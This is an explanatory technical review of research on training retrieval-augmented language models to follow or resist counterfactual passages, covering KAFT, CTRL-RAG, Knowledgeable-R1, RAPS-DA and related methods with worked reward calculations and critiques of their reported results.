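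When its training data included counterfactual passages, KAFT made Google's largest PaLM model (540 billion parameters) follow altered passages 24 times as often as ordinary noisy fine-tuning did. The model also avoided copying answers from distractors 6 times as often. Without a passage, the KAFT models gave the altered answers at most about one percentage point more often than before training, so they had learned to read the false statements without memorizing them.

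Li and colleagues did not test whether KAFT models could resist a false passage. Their main test counts following one as success.

### The target answer sets the direction

In *Faithfulness-QA*, Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) produced 99,094 training passages of this kind. They used a program to swap the answers in SQuAD and TriviaQA passages, much as Longpre and colleagues had done, and made each altered answer the training target. They have not trained or tested any model on the data.

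An audit of 200 items found no errors, but it checked only things like whether the new name was present and the old one gone. The swaps can still be implausible. For example, one altered passage says that the singer David Soul, who was born in Chicago, was born in "Amritsar, Illinois". A model might learn to follow such obvious errors, or to treat these oddities as a sign that it should copy the passage's answer.

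Each item also includes the original answer, so the same data could train a model to resist false passages. In one item, the question is to whom the Virgin Mary allegedly appeared at Lourdes in 1858. The true answer is Saint Bernadette Soubirous, but the altered passage gives "Kiyomori" instead.

Suppose a model gives Kiyomori a probability of 30% after reading this, Bernadette 60%, and all other answers 10%. Treat each name as a single token. A training step then changes the score of each answer j in proportion to

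(1 if j is the target, otherwise 0) − p<sub>j</sub>,

where p<sub>j</sub> is its current probability.

| Answer | Probability now | Push if the target is Kiyomori | Push if the target is Bernadette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiyomori | 30% | +0.70 | −0.30 |
| Bernadette | 60% | −0.60 | +0.40 |
| All others | 10% | −0.10 | −0.10 |

The question, passage and model are identical in the last two columns, but the push on each name changes sign between them because the target answer is different. Over thousands of examples with altered answers as targets, the model learns to trust the passage, because copying from it lowers the loss and answering from memory raises it. With the true answers as targets, the reverse holds, and the model learns to resist the passage.

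Resistance is harder to learn, because any model can copy "Kiyomori" from the passage but has to get "Bernadette" from somewhere else. If the model never knew about Bernadette, the second kind of training can only teach it this one fact or encourage it to guess. RAAT also keeps the true answer as its target, and it avoids this problem by including an intact gold passage. However, its model can then succeed without relying on memory.

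None of these studies trained the same model twice on the same altered passages, once with the altered answers as targets and once with the true ones, so the size of the two effects is unknown. The closest evidence comes from comparing the experiments of Longpre and colleagues, who used altered answers as targets, with those of Fang and colleagues, who used true answers.

The choice of correct answer affects test scores in the same way. Sun and colleagues treated the counterfactual passages in the ConFiQA dataset as wrong context. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* uses the same dataset to test faithfulness to context, with the altered answers as correct. Its method, ProbeRAG, trains a small classifier on the model's internal states to find sentences that contradict its memory. It marks these sentences and then fine-tunes the model with an extra loss that falls as the model pays more attention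 to them:

L = (1 − λ) L<sub>answer</sub> + λ × average(1 − attention to marked words).

On the single-step questions in ConFiQA, ProbeRAG raised Llama 3.1 8B's exact match from 49.0% to 91.7%. On a benchmark that treated the passages as misinformation, most of that improvement would count as a loss. The classifier locates conflicting sentences, and it could also be used to train the model to pay less attention to them.

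### CTRL-RAG: rewarding the difference a document makes

The training methods so far compare the model's output with a fixed target. Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CTRL-RAG*, instead reward a model for answers that depend on its documents. The model writes several answers to a question q using a set of documents D, which includes some that the dataset marks as supporting. A program then calculates how much less likely each answer y becomes when one supporting document is missing:

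E(y) = log P(y | q, D) − log P(y | q, D without d*).

Here d* is the supporting document whose removal reduces the likelihood most. If E(y) exceeds a small threshold, the reward is E(y)/√T, where T is the number of tokens in the answer. Otherwise, the reward is zero. Without the division by √T, the model learned to write long, repetitive answers because they earned more reward.

Suppose a model gives each token of a four-token answer a probability of 90% with the document and 30% without it. E is then 4 ln 3, or 4.39, and the reward is 2.20. If the model knows the answer so well that removing the document lowers each probability only from 95% to 90%, E is 0.22 and the reward is at most 0.11. Both answers may be correct, but the second gets almost no reward because the document made so little difference.

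The model trains with GRPO, so an answer that cites a document or repeats its details will tend to score higher than one that gives the same fact from memory. Tan and colleagues examined one example token by token and found high rewards for document numbers and a specific date.

An answer copied from a wrong document could also earn a high reward, so Tan and colleagues tested a combined version that rescales the reward to between 0 and 1 and sets it to 0 if the response doesn't contain the reference answer. The table shows average accuracy on seven datasets. All the models started from the same kind of supervised fine-tuning.

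| Qwen3 model | Supervised only | Accuracy reward | Document reward | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, visible reasoning | 81.6 | 83.6 | 83.8 | 85.0 |
| 8B, no visible reasoning | 72.0 | 77.0 | 79.7 | 80.4 |
| 30B, visible reasoning | 80.3 | 83.1 | 85.0 | 84.9 |
| 30B, no visible reasoning | 77.6 | 80.0 | 82.3 | 83.1 |

The combined reward beat the accuracy reward by 1.4 to 3.4 points. One of the seven datasets, PRGB, replaces facts with placeholders so the model can't answer from memory. The document reward raised the 30B model with visible reasoning from 84.5 to 89.5 on PRGB, while the accuracy reward raised it to 85.9. The two rewards tied at 76.6 for the 8B model without visible reasoning, although Tan and colleagues describe a lead of more than 3 points on PRGB in every comparison.

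Accuracy without documents stayed roughly constant during training, while the benefit from documents grew. This differs from Uzunoglu and colleagues' results and suggests that a model can learn to use documents more without losing its ability to answer when there are none.

Tan and colleagues did not test whether the model could still reject a false document. They acknowledge that the reward can penalize a correct answer from memory when the documents are wrong. The combined version would not fix this. Suppose a false document counts as supporting. An answer that follows it gets zero for being wrong, and a correct answer from memory also gets zero, because the document made that answer less likely. Since the rewards are equal, GRPO favors neither answer, and the model learns nothing from the case.

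### When context should override memory

Li and colleagues give a practical reason for wanting a model to follow its context. Retraining a large model for every new fact costs too much, and changing one fact in the weights can disturb others. An operator could instead keep a list of corrections and supply the relevant ones with each question. This works only if the model follows a correction that contradicts what it learned in training.

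The argument is even stronger for private documents. If an employee asks how much parental leave their company offers, the model can recall only what is usual elsewhere, but the staff handbook has the answer. The model should sometimes defer to a user's document in the same way even when it contains errors. Someone who asks for a summary of a draft contract needs to know the date in the draft, even if that date is wrong.

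In these cases, over-trust causes very few errors. Suppose the search finds the right handbook passage for 90 of 100 questions, and the model could answer 5 of the 100 from memory, independently of whether the search succeeds. On average, the search fails and memory is right for only 0.5 questions, so a model that always trusts the search loses at most that many correct answers. A model that has learned to be sceptical and rejects a tenth of the passages it needs loses between eight and nine.

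Following the right passage doesn't help with the 10 questions where the search fails. KAFT trains the model to answer from memory when a passage is irrelevant, so the model might present a typical amount of parental leave as the company's own policy. For private information, declining to answer would be a better training target.

The open web is different because anyone can publish a false page. Li and colleagues suggest extending their ranking to several sources, with trusted ones above the model's memory and less reliable ones below it, but they did not train such a model. Its input would need to show where each passage came from. For an altered passage, the training target could then be the altered answer if the source was trusted and the true answer if it wasn't. Without source information, the two kinds of example would contradict each other, and the model could at best split its probability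 between the answers in proportion to how often each had been the target.

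## Knowledgeable-R1: rewarding the choice between memory and context

Pages from the open web seldom come with a reliable label, so a model often has to judge from a passage and its own memory which to follow. Knowledgeable-R1 trains this choice with reinforcement learning. Unlike CTRL-RAG, which rewards answers for depending on the documents, it rewards any correct answer and also trains the model on answers written without documents. Lin, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement*, first released in June 2025 and presented at ICLR in 2026. They tested each model on both correct and false passages, so their results show the losses as well as the gains from resisting retrieved text.

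### The ConFiQA conflict data

Most of the evidence comes from ConFiQA, a dataset that Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*, built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They chose facts about popular Wikipedia subjects, which models are likely to know. GPT-4 wrote a true passage around each fact, and Bi and colleagues then replaced the answer in the passage with another name of the same type. The dataset has three sets of 6,000 questions:

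- QA, where each question needs one fact and the passage gets it wrong
- MR (multi-hop reasoning), where each question needs a chain of two to four facts and one is wrong
- MC (multi-conflicts), where every fact in the chain is wrong

One MC question asks for the head of state of the country where the English footballer Bobby Moore held citizenship. Moore was a citizen of the United Kingdom, so the correct answer is Charles III. In the altered passages, Moore is an American and Željko Komšić, a Bosnian politician, is president of the United States.

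Bi and colleagues count Komšić as the right answer because they want models to follow their context. They used DPO to make models prefer responses that gave Komšić as the answer over those that gave Charles III. After this training, Qwen2 7B followed the altered passage on 74.3% of QA questions, up from 24.0%. With supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone, the share was 24.8%.

Lin and colleagues reverse the target, so Charles III is the correct answer. They also use passages that support the true answer, and train on equal shares of correct and false contexts.

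### Three kinds of answer

In ordinary GRPO with retrieved passages, every answer sampled for a question may repeat the same false claim from a passage and score zero. No answer then scores above the group's average, so the model learns nothing from the questions where it relies most on the passage.

Knowledgeable-R1 avoids this problem by scoring three kinds of answer. For each training question, the model writes 16 memory answers from the question alone and 16 context answers from the question and its passages. An answer receives a reward if it matches the reference answer.

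The third kind reuses the memory answers instead of generating new ones. For each answer, the program calculates how likely the model would be to produce the same words with the passages in the prompt. The answer keeps its reward, and training raises or lowers this probability based on that reward. The model can therefore learn to answer "Charles III" even when the prompt contains the false passages and it would never have tried that answer there by itself.

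Each response includes the model's reasoning as well as its final answer. The model writes a memory answer without seeing the passages, so the reasoning doesn't discuss them. Re-scoring therefore teaches the model to reason as if the passages were absent, rather than to weigh them against what it knows.

### Comparing answers within and across groups

Training uses a number called the advantage, which is positive for answers the model should make more likely and negative for the rest. With R as an answer's reward, the three advantages are

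A<sub>memory</sub> = (R − mean<sub>M</sub>) / sd<sub>M</sub>

A<sub>context</sub> = (R − mean<sub>C</sub>) / sd<sub>C</sub> + (R − mean<sub>P</sub>) / sd<sub>P</sub>

A<sub>re-scored</sub> = (R − mean<sub>P</sub>) / sd<sub>P</sub>.

M is the group of memory answers, C the group of context answers, and P a pool containing the context answers and the re-scored memory answers. Each standard deviation (sd) puts the rewards on a common scale. Lin and colleagues give context answers two terms so that the model will favor context when both sources are right, since retrieved text is more often up to date.

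Suppose the model writes four memory answers and four context answers to the Bobby Moore question, with the false passages as context. Three memory answers and one context answer are right. The pool then has four right answers out of eight, so its mean and standard deviation are both 0.5.

| Answer | Number | Within its group | Within the pool | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, right | 3 | +0.58 | – | +0.58 |
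| Memory, wrong | 1 | −1.73 | – | −1.73 |
| Context, right | 1 | +1.73 | +1.00 | +2.73 |
| Context, wrong | 3 | −0.58 | −1.00 | −1.58 |
| Re-scored, right | 3 | – | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Re-scored, wrong | 1 | – | −1.00 | −1.00 |

If all four context answers were wrong, comparing them only with each other would give each an advantage of zero. In the pool, each would still get −0.77, and each of the three correct memory answers would get +1.29, a signal that ordinary GRPO lacks.

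### Softening the penalty for relying on memory

Over a whole batch, context answers usually earn more than memory answers, so the pool comparison would tend to teach the model to abandon its memory. To counter this, Knowledgeable-R1 multiplies the negative advantages of re-scored answers by a factor β between 0.01 and 1. Positive advantages stay as they are. The program resets β from the totals in each batch:

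β = (S<sub>context</sub> − S<sub>+</sub>) / S<sub>−</sub>.

S<sub>context</sub> is the sum of the advantages of the context answers, and S<sub>+</sub> and S<sub>−</sub> are the sums of the positive and negative advantages of the re-scored answers. Rearranging gives S<sub>+</sub> + βS<sub>−</sub> = S<sub>context</sub>, so as long as β stays within its limits, scaling the negative advantages by β makes the re-scored answers' total advantage equal to that of the context answers.

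Suppose a batch has the Bobby Moore question and three others whose passages are true. Each of those three has one right memory answer and three right context answers, the reverse of the Bobby Moore question. The context advantages add up to −2 for the Bobby Moore question and +2 for each of the others, for a total of 4. The positive re-scored advantages add up to 6 and the negative ones to −10, so β is (4 − 6)/(−10), or 0.2. A wrong memory answer now gets −0.2 instead of −1.

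Softening the penalties protects memory, but the model may also learn to ignore evidence. Many of the softened penalties apply to wrong memory answers when the passages were right, and these are the cases where the model most needs to learn to rely on the passages instead.

In training on the MC set, β fell from 0.23 to 0.01 within eight steps. Lin and colleagues interpret this as the model quickly recognizing that the context is unreliable. But under their formula, β falls when context answers receive higher rewards than memory answers, which suggests the opposite.

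Softening is essential. Averaged over correct and false contexts on the MC set, accuracy was 48.05% without softening (β fixed at 1) and 56.03% with β fixed at 0.01. Ordinary GRPO averaged 48.55%, so the extra kinds of answer brought no benefit by themselves. The adaptive rule reached 56.43%, barely more than the fixed 0.01, but its advantage was larger on the single-fact QA set, at 54.85% against 52.83%.

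### The gain on false passages and the cost on true ones

The table gives exact-match scores on the MR set, where one fact in the chain is false. "Plain RAG" is the untrained model with the passages in its prompt. The two training methods used the same data and the same number of sampled answers.

| Model | Context | Plain RAG | Ordinary GRPO | Knowledgeable-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | Correct | 55.12 | 70.96 | 66.17 |
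| | Wrong | 13.47 | 19.87 | 28.79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Correct | 65.68 | 77.56 | 75.08 |
| | Wrong | 13.47 | 26.94 | 43.94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Correct | 64.85 | 78.05 | 73.76 |
| | Wrong | 22.90 | 41.58 | 55.39 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Correct | 63.20 | 73.60 | 70.63 |
| | Wrong | 22.22 | 38.89 | 47.81 |

Knowledgeable-R1 scored 9 to 17 points higher than ordinary GRPO when the context was wrong and 2 to 5 points lower when it was right. The claim in the paper's abstract of no degradation with accurate context is true relative to plain RAG, but plain RAG had no training, and the fair comparison is with a model trained on the same questions.

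The percentages are consistent with test sets of about 600 questions, so a single loss of two or three points could be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for four losses out of four. Results with correct context were mixed on the other two sets, MC and QA. Llama gained half a point on MC and lost 2.6 on QA, while Qwen2.5 7B lost 1.9 on MC and gained 0.9 on QA. The smallest model had the worst result, falling from 70.61 to 59.80 on MC.

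On the MR set, Knowledgeable-R1 beats ordinary GRPO overall with Qwen2.5 7B when fewer than about 87% of contexts are correct. For Llama, the limit is about 76%, and for the 3B model on MC it is about 56%. These limits assume that the remaining contexts are all false in the way ConFiQA's are, a much more hostile setting than an ordinary Wikipedia search.

### The four cases

Lin and colleagues also sorted the results for Qwen2.5 7B by whether the untrained model could answer from memory and whether the context was right. The paper labels these figures as MR, but they match its results for MC, where every fact in the chain is altered.

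| Training | Both right | Only memory right | Only context right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 93.15 | 46.50 | 72.20 | 10.42 |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 95.21 | 79.62 | 69.06 | 22.62 |
| Without training on memory answers | 95.89 | 75.80 | 69.06 | 21.51 |
| Without the pool term for context answers | 93.15 | 66.88 | 71.75 | 14.41 |
| Without adaptive softening | 93.15 | 52.23 | 72.65 | 10.20 |

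Accuracy rose by 33 points in cases where only the model's memory was right, so over-trust in the context fell sharply. The model also became slightly more likely to ignore good evidence, with accuracy falling by 3 points where only the context was right. Removing the softening reversed most of both changes, so the same mechanism seems to produce them.

Surprisingly, accuracy in the last column more than doubled. This large group contains the questions that neither the model's memory nor the context could answer, so better choosing between the two sources can't explain the gain. When the percentages are converted into counts, Knowledgeable-R1 correctly answered 107 more of the 608 questions with false context than ordinary GRPO did. Of these, 52 came from questions the untrained model had known and 55 from questions it had not. Trusting memory that was already right can therefore account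 for only about half of the improvement against false passages.

Part of the improvement was better recall. Lin and colleagues tested the models without passages on the questions that the MR set pairs with false contexts. The untrained model got 25.9% right, the model trained with ordinary GRPO got 31.5%, and Knowledgeable-R1 got 36.7%. Training may have taught the model to use reasoning to recall facts it had partly memorized, or to word its answers in the form that exact match accepts. It may also have taught the model new facts, since the training and test questions draw on the same pool of about 5,000 subjects.

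With the false passages added, Knowledgeable-R1 scored 43.9%, higher than with no passages. MR passages contain true statements as well as the altered one, so the model may have used the true parts. Obvious substitutions may also have helped it identify which part of the chain to distrust.

On the single-fact QA set, the effects were much smaller. Accuracy rose from 62.5% to 66.0% when only memory was right, and from 72.0% to 73.1% when only the context was right.

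### Contradictory, irrelevant and incomplete passages

Lin and colleagues ran three more tests. In the first, the passages contradicted each other; in the second, they were irrelevant to the question; and in the third, they mixed evidence with distractors. The second test used questions from a Chinese pharmacists' licensing exam. For the third, the models were trained on HotpotQA and also tested on two similar datasets they had not seen.

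| Passages | Qwen2.5 7B, GRPO | Qwen2.5 7B, Knowledgeable-R1 | Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO | Llama 3.1 8B, Knowledgeable-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory | 75.33 | 76.33 | 76.58 | 73.67 |
| Irrelevant | 66.50 | 67.57 | 47.56 | 49.61 |
| Mixed, HotpotQA | 27.93 | 31.45 | 34.84 | 37.06 |
| Mixed, 2WikiMQA | 33.95 | 37.52 | 41.22 | 45.37 |
| Mixed, Musique | 11.79 | 12.04 | 16.59 | 14.69 |

The paper says that Knowledgeable-R1 handled contradictory passages best with both models, but its table shows a loss of almost 3 points with Llama. Qwen2.5 14B's score also fell, from 74.0 to 72.5. When one of the passages is true, working out which one to believe is more useful than falling back on memory, but the re-scored answers give the model no practice at choosing between passages.

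The gains of 2 to 4 points with mixed passages on HotpotQA and 2WikiMQA are more encouraging, because those passages are much closer to what a search engine returns than ConFiQA's are.

### Does the model just learn the noise rate?

A model could score well on ConFiQA by learning that about half of all contexts are false and relying less on context in general. To check for this, Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B with different shares of false context and tested it on the MR set.

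| False context in training | Method | Correct context | Wrong context |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | Plain RAG | 65.68 | 13.47 |
| 1% | Ordinary GRPO | 73.60 | 14.31 |
| 1% | Knowledgeable-R1 | 72.11 | 17.34 |
| 25% | Ordinary GRPO | 74.92 | 20.03 |
| 25% | Knowledgeable-R1 | 73.76 | 29.29 |
| 50% | Ordinary GRPO | 77.56 | 26.94 |
| 50% | Knowledgeable-R1 | 75.08 | 43.94 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that Knowledgeable-R1 learns a real decision boundary, and not merely how often context is wrong, because it still beat ordinary GRPO when 1% of the training passages were false. But its lead was only 3 points, compared with 17 at 50%. Nearly all of its resistance to false passages disappeared at 1%, and its score of 17.34 was less than 4 points above that of a model with no training.

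The column for correct context supports their claim better. As the share of false passages rose, the model's accuracy with correct context went up from 72.11 to 75.08. A model that had simply grown more suspicious should have rejected more true passages. This one was evidently learning to distinguish true context from false, at least as ConFiQA makes them, and it needed many false examples to do so. The experiment changes both the number and the share of false examples, so it can't show which matters. Adding true examples while keeping the number of false ones fixed would separate the two effects.

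These results are also evidence against matching the training mixture to the expected rate of bad retrieval. If 99% of contexts in use are correct, the model trained at that rate would score about 71.6, and the one trained on an even split about 74.8. Ordinary GRPO shows the same pattern. The paper doesn't explain why training on more false passages should improve performance on true ones, and each row appears to come from a single run.

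### Moving the balance

Training maximizes a weighted sum of three objectives, one for each kind of answer, and the weights affect how much the model relies on its context. These results are for Qwen2.5 7B on the MC set.

| Weights (memory : context : re-scored) | Correct context | Wrong context |
|---|---|---|
| 0 : 1 : 0 (ordinary GRPO) | 77.36 | 19.74 |
| 0 : 1 : 1 | 75.68 | 35.53 |
| 1 : 1 : 1 (default) | 75.51 | 37.34 |
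| 1 : 2 : 1 | 78.04 | 32.73 |

Doubling the weight on context answers lowered resistance to false passages by 4.6 points and recovered 2.5 points with correct context. That version scored higher than ordinary GRPO with both false and correct context. Its lead with correct context is about four questions, so it is safer to call the two equal there, but it kept a 13-point advantage against false passages. The loss with correct context under the default weights is therefore partly a choice. Lin and colleagues say they preferred the default because it prioritizes safety against false context. They report this comparison for only one model and one set, so it's unclear whether the same weights would have rescued the 3B model.

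### What the reward and the data leave out

An exact-match reward gives zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". A guess can only raise the reward, so training encourages the model to guess when neither its memory nor the retrieved context has the answer.

The largest model had 14 billion parameters. All the passages came from the datasets rather than a live search, and the false ones in ConFiQA were all constructed the same way. The model could have learned to recognize signs of that method, as RAAT's model could have with passages built from ChatGPT's false answers. When Lin and colleagues increased the number of misleading passages from one to eight, accuracy fell only from 43.9% to 40.1%. They leave open how the model responds to different proportions of wrong passages, such as one in five compared with four in five.

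A later paper, *Regime-Aware Peer Specialization for Robust RAG under Heterogeneous Knowledge Conflicts*, reports a test on unfamiliar data from ConflictQA, whose contexts either support the right answer or contradict it. Knowledgeable-R1 scored 36.5, ordinary GRPO 36.3 and plain RAG 34.3. Supervised fine-tuning on mixed data did better than all three, at 39.7. Each score combines both kinds of context, so greater resistance to misleading contexts could have been offset by less use of good ones. Knowledgeable-R1's large advantage on ConFiQA did not carry over to overall accuracy on ConflictQA. The paper's figures for Knowledgeable-R1 on the original tests match the published ones, so they are not a replication.

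### Separate teachers for trust and resistance

That paper's own method, RAPS-DA, is based on the idea that using good context and resisting bad context make conflicting demands on one model. It fine-tunes three copies of Qwen2.5 7B as teachers, each on a different kind of context. The table gives average exact-match scores. "Useful" includes partly relevant passages, and "mixed" covers contradictory and irrelevant ones.

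| Model | Useful context | Mixed context | False context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 42.6 | 60.9 | 10.9 |
| Teacher trained on useful context | 60.5 | 59.7 | 11.0 |
| Teacher trained on mixed context | 57.7 | 77.7 | 30.5 |
| Teacher trained on false context | 35.8 | 53.2 | 47.2 |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 52.1 | 72.0 | 36.9 |
| RAPS-DA student | 59.5 | 78.6 | 48.1 |

The teacher that saw only false context became worse than the untrained model at using good context, which shows the trade-off. The student avoids most of this trade-off. It writes its own answers, and the teacher for the kind of context it was given then supplies a target probability for each token. Training increasingly focuses on the tokens where the teachers disagree. Only the student is needed after training, and it has to recognize the kind of context by itself.

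RAPS-DA beat Knowledgeable-R1 in all three columns and scored 42.7 on ConflictQA. A single model can evidently do better at both tasks than Knowledgeable-R1, so resistance doesn't have to cause as large a loss as Lin and colleagues measured. However, RAPS-DA needs each training example to be labeled with the kind of context it contains, and outside artificial datasets someone would have to supply those labels.

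### Setting the level of trust after training

Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, object to any method that fixes its preference before use, and they list Knowledgeable-R1 among these. If a model scores S<sub>right</sub> on right contexts and S<sub>wrong</sub> on wrong ones, its score when a share π of contexts is right is

S(π) = π S<sub>right</sub> + (1 − π) S<sub>wrong</sub>,

which is a straight line. A system that knew π could adjust its behavior and do at least as well as the best fixed method at every point. This assumes that only the share of right contexts changes, not what right and wrong contexts look like. The objection doesn't mean that Knowledgeable-R1 treats every passage alike, only that the same question and passage get the same treatment whether the source is usually reliable or usually not.

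Their alternative keeps the context's answer and the memory's answer separate, estimates the probability that each is right, and lets the user set π. It then adjusts the probability P of an answer taken from the context:

logit P′ = logit P + logit π − logit π<sub>0</sub>,

where logit P is ln(P/(1 − P)) and π<sub>0</sub> is the share of right contexts in training. Suppose an answer has a probability of 40% after training with one right context in four. If three in four are right in use, its odds are multiplied by nine and its probability rises to 86%. The system answers only if its best candidate is above 50%, the correct threshold when a wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns and declining costs nothing.

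On Pham and Tran's own test of altered facts from Wikidata, their system scored 45.3 with Qwen3.5 35B, and the best competing method scored 29.4. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Pham and Tran did not run Knowledgeable-R1, so the two systems can't be compared directly. The estimated probabilities also transferred poorly to other text. On ClashEval, with Llama 3.1 8B, the system gave an average probability of 49% to answers that were right only 18% of the time. On questions about housing law, where the models' own knowledge was poor, the Qwen version scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for the same model simply reading the passages.
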